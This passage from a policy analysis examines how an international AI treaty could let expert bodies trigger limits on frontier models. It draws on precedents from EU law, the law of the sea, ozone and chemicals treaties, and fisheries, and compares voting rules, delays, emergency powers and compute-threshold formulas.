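A concurring judge in the NRDC case stressed that the decision did not settle whether American courts must follow the rulings of an international tribunal. The Supreme Court largely answered that question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a judgment of the International Court of Justice, though binding on the United States internationally, was not enforceable domestic law without further action by Congress. An AI treaty would therefore need a clear implementing statute whether its findings came from scientists or judges. Congress could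 still override the treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, so the implementing statute could not make the trigger permanent.

### How much discretion can EU law delegate?

EU judges have dealt more directly with how much power a specialist body may hold. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review, but not wide discretion that would let another body make economic policy. This rule became known as the Meroni doctrine.

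The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014, in a case about short selling, which lets investors bet that a price will fall. An EU regulation allowed ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to restrict short selling in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court accepted that ESMA would have to make some difficult judgements, but it upheld the power because the regulation set conditions for using it, required consultation and made the measures temporary, and because courts could review them. ESMA was also a public body created by EU legislators, unlike the scrap bodies.

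ESMA's later use of the power closely resembles the emergency triggers in AI treaty drafts. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, ESMA lowered the threshold for reporting short positions to regulators from 0.2% of a company's share capital to 0.1%. It renewed the change every three months for a year, and the Commission later made the lower threshold permanent. A specialist body could therefore act at once while a political institution decided on the lasting rule. However, the measure only required reporting, and a ban on training an AI model would face much closer scrutiny.

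The Court also applied the distinction to an international body in 1977, when it examined a proposed fund to reduce overcapacity in Rhine shipping. It objected to other parts of the agreement but saw no need to resolve the delegation problem, because the fund's powers were precise enough to count as merely executive. On that reasoning, a body that measured models against a threshold in the treaty would be legally safer than one that decided how much risk was acceptable. The doctrine may also help explain why the EU's scientific panel can send alerts about AI models but only the Commission can designate them.

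### What does Chinese practice suggest?

China's constitution does not specify how treaties take effect in domestic law. The Standing Committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, and the State Council approves many others. China usually carries them out through domestic laws and regulations. No Chinese court appears to have ruled on a question like the one in the NRDC case, so the best evidence is what China has accepted in other treaties.

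China has accepted majority rule over technical limits where the treaty offered no alternative. It belongs to the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, under which changes can bind it without new ratification. But when it joined the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, which offers a choice, it declared that each new listing would need its ratification. The Standing Committee approved the listing of endosulfan in August 2013, more than two years after governments had adopted it. China would probably keep that control under an AI treaty that offered the same choice.

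China is warier of outside rulings on sovereignty and security. It refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. The treaty's legal form could therefore matter less than whether Chinese leaders saw an AI threshold as a technical limit or a constraint on national security.

### Why do states accept a scientific ruling on the seabed?

The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf shows that states will let scientists influence even the extent of their rights over territory. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, every coastal state has rights over the seabed up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. If its continental margin extends further, the state can claim more, according to a formula:

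- It may draw the limit up to 60 nautical miles beyond the foot of the continental slope, or where the layer of sediment is at least 1% as thick as the distance back to the foot.
- The limit must also lie within 350 nautical miles of the coast, or within 100 nautical miles of the line where the sea is 2,500 metres deep.

The state sends its data to the Commission, whose 21 members are specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography. A group of seven normally examines the data and drafts recommendations, which the Commission can approve by a two-thirds majority. The state then sets its own limits, which are "final and binding" if it sets them on the basis of the recommendations. If the state disagrees with the recommendations, it can make a revised or new submission.

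States accepted this in the 1970s and early 1980s as part of a bargain. Countries with wide continental margins wanted rights beyond 200 miles, while others wanted to stop them from claiming ever more of the seabed. The formula gave both sides some certainty, and scientists applying it would attract less suspicion than diplomats.

The Commission cannot draw a boundary itself, and its recommendations do not settle boundaries between neighbours. Under its own rules, it considers a disputed area only if every state in the dispute agrees. China's objection has helped keep it from examining Malaysia and Vietnam's 2009 joint submission for part of the South China Sea. Governments also pay the expenses of the members they nominate, which gives them an obvious way to gain influence.

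The process is also slow. Russia made the first submission in 2001, and in 2002 the Commission asked for better evidence on the Arctic. Russia revised its submission in 2015, and the Commission endorsed most of it in 2023. A two-decade process can work for rock and sediment, but AI models change too fast for it.

The incentives differ even more than the speed. A coastal state wants the Commission's approval because it makes a valuable claim more secure, whereas an AI developer's government would usually gain nothing from a finding that a model is dangerous. Drafters could make approval valuable for AI too, for example by letting companies sell an approved model in every member state without further national tests. But today's tests would justify only temporary approval.

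The United States has never joined the convention. In December 2023 it announced its own limits, covering about a million square kilometres of seabed, without a recommendation from the Commission, but said it had followed the treaty's formula. It was evidently willing to use an international scientific standard while keeping the decision for itself.

### Would the United States and China accept findings they cannot veto?

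In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. At an AI summit in New Delhi that month, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States is unlikely to accept a binding trigger soon, given that it objects even to a panel that gives non-binding advice.

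China takes a more favorable position on international institutions than the United States does, but it has not offered to be bound by one. Neither country signed the September call for a new institution. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, described the two countries as moving further apart.

Both governments belong to the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, so neither insists on a veto in every field. But those treaties concern substances that had substitutes or that few governments openly wanted to keep. Bradley and Kelley expect delegation to have especially serious drawbacks for states when it concerns security, and both governments treat advanced AI as a source of economic and military power. Each might still accept a finding against its own companies if it were confident that the same test would restrain the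 other's. Both would need to see how the experts reached their findings, since either could suspect the panel of favouring its rival.

A serious incident could make both governments more willing to sign. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to define a narrow mandate or pass implementing laws, and frightened leaders might give the experts more power than they would later tolerate. Drafting the mandate and the laws in advance would therefore be useful even while neither government is ready to sign.

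### Would other states accept a body run by two?

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes. This might persuade them to join, but it would leave other countries with little say over a danger they share. Some governments might accept this because the limits would mainly restrain the two leading powers. But their own researchers and chip owners would also face restrictions, and these governments might fear that the two powers would relax the rules for themselves while keeping everyone else behind.

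The Antarctic Treaty has faced a similar complaint. Twelve states signed it in 1959, and states that join later get a vote only if they do substantial research in Antarctica. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the UN against what it saw as an exclusive club. Bodansky quotes a commentator who thought the system's survival depended on its legitimacy among a wide range of countries. The voting members gave India a vote in 1983 and China one in 1985. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, but without a vote.

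An AI body could likewise start small and admit more states under published criteria. A research requirement like the Antarctic Treaty's would favour rich countries, since few others can afford to train or test the most advanced models. Even if the United States and China kept control over what followed from the panel's findings, other states could still nominate experts, see the evidence in confidence and insist that the findings be published. Either country could block a new restriction, but only after scientists from several continents had publicly identified the danger.

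## Which voting and timing rules would suit an AI treaty?

An AI treaty would probably work best if experts could impose a narrow limit immediately and governments then had a few months to decide whether to keep it. Ordinary treaty procedures take about a year, long enough for AI systems to become several times more capable. The voting rule matters too, because some rules would let one or two of the countries that host leading developers block any restriction.

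| Mechanism | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Majority | Opt-out | Time to effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | Expert panels | All parties | Two thirds, with majorities of developed and developing countries | None | 8 to 10 months after adoption in the 1990s | Always adopted by consensus |
| Atlantic bluefin formula | Scientists | Member governments | Usually consensus | Yes | Six months after notice | Governments accepted increases but not the first cut |
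| 1961 drug convention | WHO | 53 governments | More than half | None | On receiving notice | Governments rejected most advice on cannabis |
| 1971 drug convention | WHO | 53 governments | Two thirds | Partial | 180 days after notice | Governments postponed a vote on ketamine |
| Stockholm Convention | Expert committee | All parties | Three quarters | Yes | A year after notice | Listed three of three chemicals in 2025 |
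| Rotterdam Convention | Expert committee | All parties | Consensus | None | On a date in the decision | Listed two of ten chemicals in 2025 |
| Chemical weapons lists | Head of the secretariat | All parties | No objection, or two thirds | None | Normally 180 days after notice | Added Novichoks in almost 20 months |
| WHO emergencies | Director-General | Director-General | No vote | Advice only | At once | Late more often than premature |
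| Health Regulations amendments | No finding needed | WHO members | Consensus in 2024 | Yes | 15.5 months after adoption | Eleven states rejected the 2024 changes |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Director-General | Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China | Both countries | None | At once | Untested |

### Who could block a finding about biological attacks?

Suppose an AI treaty has 60 parties, ten of which host frontier developers. Its technical body finds that a class of models has crossed a threshold for helping people carry out biological attacks, and proposes that developers stop releasing such models. All 60 governments vote on the proposal.

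| Rule | Needed to adopt | Smallest group that can block | Could the ten frontier states block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 votes | 30 states | No, they need 20 others |
| Two thirds | 40 votes | 21 states | No, they need 11 others |
| Double majority | 40 votes, including 6 frontier states and 26 others | 5 frontier states | Yes |
| Consensus | No objection | 1 state | Yes, any one of them |
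| Tacit acceptance, stopped by more than a third | No more than 20 objections | 21 states | No, they need 11 others |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Silence | None | No, but each can exempt itself |

The double majority shifts power sharply towards the ten frontier states. Five of them can block the restriction, because a 5–5 split is not a majority. The separate majority for the other 50 states never makes a difference, because reaching 40 votes requires at least 30 of them even if all ten frontier states vote in favour.

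The effect of tacit acceptance depends on what an objection does. If enough objections stop a change for everyone, a treaty that counted AI chips the way the shipping convention SOLAS counts merchant tonnage would let a country with half of the world's chips block a change alone. If an objection exempts only the objector, nobody can stop the restriction, but it may end up binding only countries that have no frontier developers. This worry is realistic, since *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* lists 20 states for which a new chemical listing takes effect only once they ratify it, including China, India, South Korea and Canada.

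The size of the frontier group matters as much as the majority required. If only the United States and China belong to it, a majority of the group means both of them, so each has a veto. The double majority then produces the same result as the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Once a third state joins, it takes two members to block a decision. The two leading powers would therefore have a reason to define the group narrowly, and a country with a smaller AI industry would have a reason to argue for a lower membership threshold.

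The European Union's governments adopt about 80% of its laws by a double majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. At least 55% of member states must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of the population. A blocking minority must also include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a law on their own. An AI treaty could likewise require at least three frontier states to block a restriction. If there were only two frontier states, though, they could not block a restriction even together, and they might refuse to join.

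Governments may seldom use their blocking power. The ozone treaty's parties have never voted on an adjustment. SWP (2024), a German research institute, analysed public votes in the EU since 2010 and found that governments generally seek consensus even where a majority would do, and that they almost never outvote larger groups of states. The exact majority therefore probably matters less than whether a vote is possible, as the contrast between the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions suggests.

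A treaty can also use different voting rules for different questions. Under the Stockholm Convention, three quarters of the parties voting can list a chemical, but changing the criteria experts use to screen chemicals requires consensus, according to the convention's *Amendments*. This protects a minority of parties from a majority that would redefine danger to cover the minority's products. Consensus might suit an AI treaty's definition of a dangerous capability. It would be a bad rule for changing the tests, since models can reach the top scores within a year or two and experts then need new tests.

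### How much growth does a delay allow?

The timing rules determine how capable models will be by the time a restriction applies. If the complexity of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/D</sup> over a delay of t months. The UN's scientific panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. At that rate, complexity grows by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 in 30 days, 1.8 to 2.8 in six months and 3.3 to 8 in a year.

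| Procedure | Delay | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change under Scher and colleagues' draft | None | 1 | 1 |
| The same change, if governments had to approve it first | 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Drug listings of March 2026, from review to vote | 5 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Chemical weapons lists, if nobody objects | 360 days | 3.2 | 7.8 |
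| Ozone adjustment, usual minimum | 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| Ozone adjustment of 1995, including notice | 14 months | 4 | 11 |
| Novichok listing | Almost 20 months | 7 | 30 |

For ozone, the usual minimum is six months' notice before the meeting, plus a six-month wait after the UN notifies the parties of the result.

By the same formula, if governments wanted task complexity to grow by no more than half between a finding and a binding rule, they would have about four months at the slower pace and ten weeks at the faster one. Even the recent drug listings took longer than that.

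The trend may not hold, and its recent pace is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, but the recent figures shifted when METR changed its set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, made up a large share of developers' compute spending. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

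The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The results also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that the tasks models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter when the work involved using a computer visually.

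Newer evidence supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks where success depends on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models could handle in practice, and the real figure grew more slowly from June to October.

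None of these studies measures help with biological attacks, so the table gives only a rough idea of the harm a delay could do. But the conclusion that a year is too long does not depend on the fastest estimates. If doubling took 14 months, twice the slower figure, complexity would still grow by a factor of 1.8 in a year.

### Should an emergency limit lapse unless governments confirm it?

A temporary limit lets experts act before a dangerous model spreads, and if they are wrong, developers lose only weeks or months. The EU's securities regulator used such a power successfully in 2020, though only to require more reports. A company would fight a limit on releasing its main product much harder than it would fight a reporting requirement.

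The best argument against automatic lapse is that an unwilling government only has to wait for a measure to expire. Scher and colleagues' draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reimpose a tighter threshold after it expires.

Thirty days is also too short to check a difficult finding. METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. A 90-day limit would give outside experts time to repeat the tests and governments more time to consult their legislatures. The treaty could allow a second 90 days only if the experts produced new evidence, so that they could not make a temporary limit permanent by renewing it.

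### Should a finding stand unless a majority rejects it?

Under a reversed vote, governments need a majority to reject a finding rather than to adopt it. In the 60-party example, if rejection took two thirds, the ten frontier states would need 30 allies to stop the restriction, compared with 11 under an ordinary two-thirds rule. The experts' finding would stand if governments did nothing, which is valuable when governments are slow or divided.

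Governments have accepted such rules before. Under the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a 50% cut in CFCs would take effect unless a large majority decided otherwise. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* (2014) describes how the EU adopted reversed voting in 2011 for decisions such as sanctions under its budget rules, which governments had enforced weakly. A sanction that the Commission recommended would stand unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it.

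The EU's experience also supports the main objection, that governments have more reason to pressure the body making a decision when they cannot easily stop it. In July 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had broken the deficit rules, and governments agreed. Experts on AI might likewise soften a finding if they knew it would almost certainly take effect. Governments never tried to cancel the CFC cut, so neither case shows that a reversed vote can overcome strong opposition, and whether it could do so in an AI treaty remains conjecture.

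Scher and colleagues' draft already uses something similar for individual training runs. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause a run until it judges that continuing is safe. The pause has no fixed end, but the United States or China can veto it. The draft also requires written approval from both countries' inspectors before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP begins, so either country can block a new run of that size.

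### Should governments agree on the response beforehand?

Governments can bargain more fairly over a response before they know whose model will trigger it. Agreeing in advance also saves time, because a finding does not start a new negotiation. For the biological threshold, a treaty annex could require developers to withhold a model's weights (the files that let others run it) and to screen its users. Governments could keep the decision on whether to ban further training.

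Fisheries formulas are good evidence that governments will agree to consequences in advance, at least while those consequences are mild, but weaker evidence that they will follow through. ICCAT's members departed from the first catch cut that their bluefin formula produced. Setting the response in advance can also shift the political fight to the scientific finding that triggers it.

The European vaccine contracts of 2009 also show that a fixed response can be a poor match for the scientific finding that triggers it. An AI treaty should therefore fix responses only for dangers that experts can describe precisely. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, recommends a similar approach: a framework convention with a wide scope but specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Governments could add other dangers in later protocols.

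### Would graded alerts help?

Experts who must choose between a full alarm and silence may hesitate too long, as critics of the WHO's emergency system have argued. Graded alarms would also let governments start cheap monitoring on a suspicion too weak to justify a ban.

An intermediate alert level gives a divided committee an easy compromise, so the committee might choose the lower alert when the evidence supports the higher one. Investors and foreign governments could also react to the lower alert as if it were the higher one. Governments never adopted an intermediate alert for health emergencies, so nobody knows whether it would have brought earlier action. An AI treaty could avoid the complexity of the WHO's old influenza scale by using only two grades, with extra testing at the first and restrictions at the second.

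### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

The best reason to make tightening easier than loosening is that governments can relax a limit that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to resist short-term pressure to relax thresholds, so loosening them requires the consent of both the United States and China. But a lasting cut to the thresholds also requires both countries' consent, which makes change hard in both directions.

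Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, any party may adopt stricter rules at home without asking the others. An adjustment to the treaty's limits needs the same majority whether it tightens or loosens them.

A rule that makes limits easier to impose than to lift can preserve mistakes. Suppose 31 of the 60 parties could impose a limit but lifting it took 40. Then 21 states with no frontier developers could keep it in force indefinitely, even if the other 39, including all ten frontier states, thought the danger had passed. Cannabis stayed in the strictest drug schedule for 59 years and was removed by a margin of two votes, even though removal needed only a simple majority. Governments that expect a limit to be permanent will also resist it harder at the start.

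An expiry date for each limit would reduce that fear. But Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to end can spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and that lobbyists can focus their efforts on the expiry date. A long enough term, with a review of the evidence well before it ends, might limit both problems, but no existing treaty is similar enough to test this.

States that cannot loosen a limit may leave the treaty instead, so the notice period for withdrawal matters. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build and members would need time to respond to a rival outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Four months allows growth of 1.5 to 2 times at the UN panel's rates. Twelve months would hold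 an unwilling state to a finding for longer, but a government that already wanted to leave might not honour the notice period.

### Who should review objections?

An independent review can make an opt-out harder to abuse. An AI treaty could follow the South Pacific fishery's approach. For example, it could let a frontier state impose strict access controls on a model instead of banning its release, if a review panel agreed that the controls would reduce the danger as much.

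The South Pacific panels have a short record, and their cases mostly concerned how to divide fish. A panel on AI would have to judge safeguards that developers want to keep secret, and a powerful government might ignore an unwelcome ruling.

Slow reviews would also be a problem. The first South Pacific panel ruled 77 days after Russia objected, and in that time task complexity would grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6. The restriction should therefore apply during the review, or a government could delay it just by objecting. Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines for compliance disputes. A government would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is enough time to supply documents but not to repeat a capability test.

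### Could a formula keep compute thresholds up to date?

Governments could agree on a formula that lowers a compute threshold as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, a threshold that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP should fall to 10<sup>24</sup> / 3<sup>t</sup> FLOP after t years. It would drop about 24% every quarter, reaching 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two.

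The technical body could replace the assumed rate with a measured one. Scher and colleagues' draft would let it test models from the monitored range of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, partly to learn whether the thresholds need revision. If new models matched the test scores of older ones with half the computation, the formula would halve the threshold. Another option is to follow the ozone treaty, whose parties can adjust how much each chemical counts toward the limits, based on how much ozone it destroys. An AI treaty could similarly keep its limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but count each operation three times if a developer used a method three times as efficient.

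Fisheries commissions have shown that formulas can settle recurring arguments, but their most successful formula has never cut a catch limit. A compute formula, by contrast, would normally only lower limits. As the limits fell, they would apply to smaller and smaller developers, since Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. Developers would also have a reason to hide efficient methods from the body that measured them.

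A cap on each change would protect developers from measurement errors but slow the response to a breakthrough. If the formula could lower the threshold by no more than half each quarter, the full reduction after another 7.2-fold advance like the transformer would take three quarterly updates.

A published schedule of cuts has a better record than a formula that ties cuts to new measurements. The ozone treaty's dated limits nearly eliminated CFC use in developed countries, though companies could sell substitutes. A schedule also gives developers time to plan and leaves less room for disputes about data. But a schedule cannot respond to a sudden advance, so the experts would still need their emergency power.
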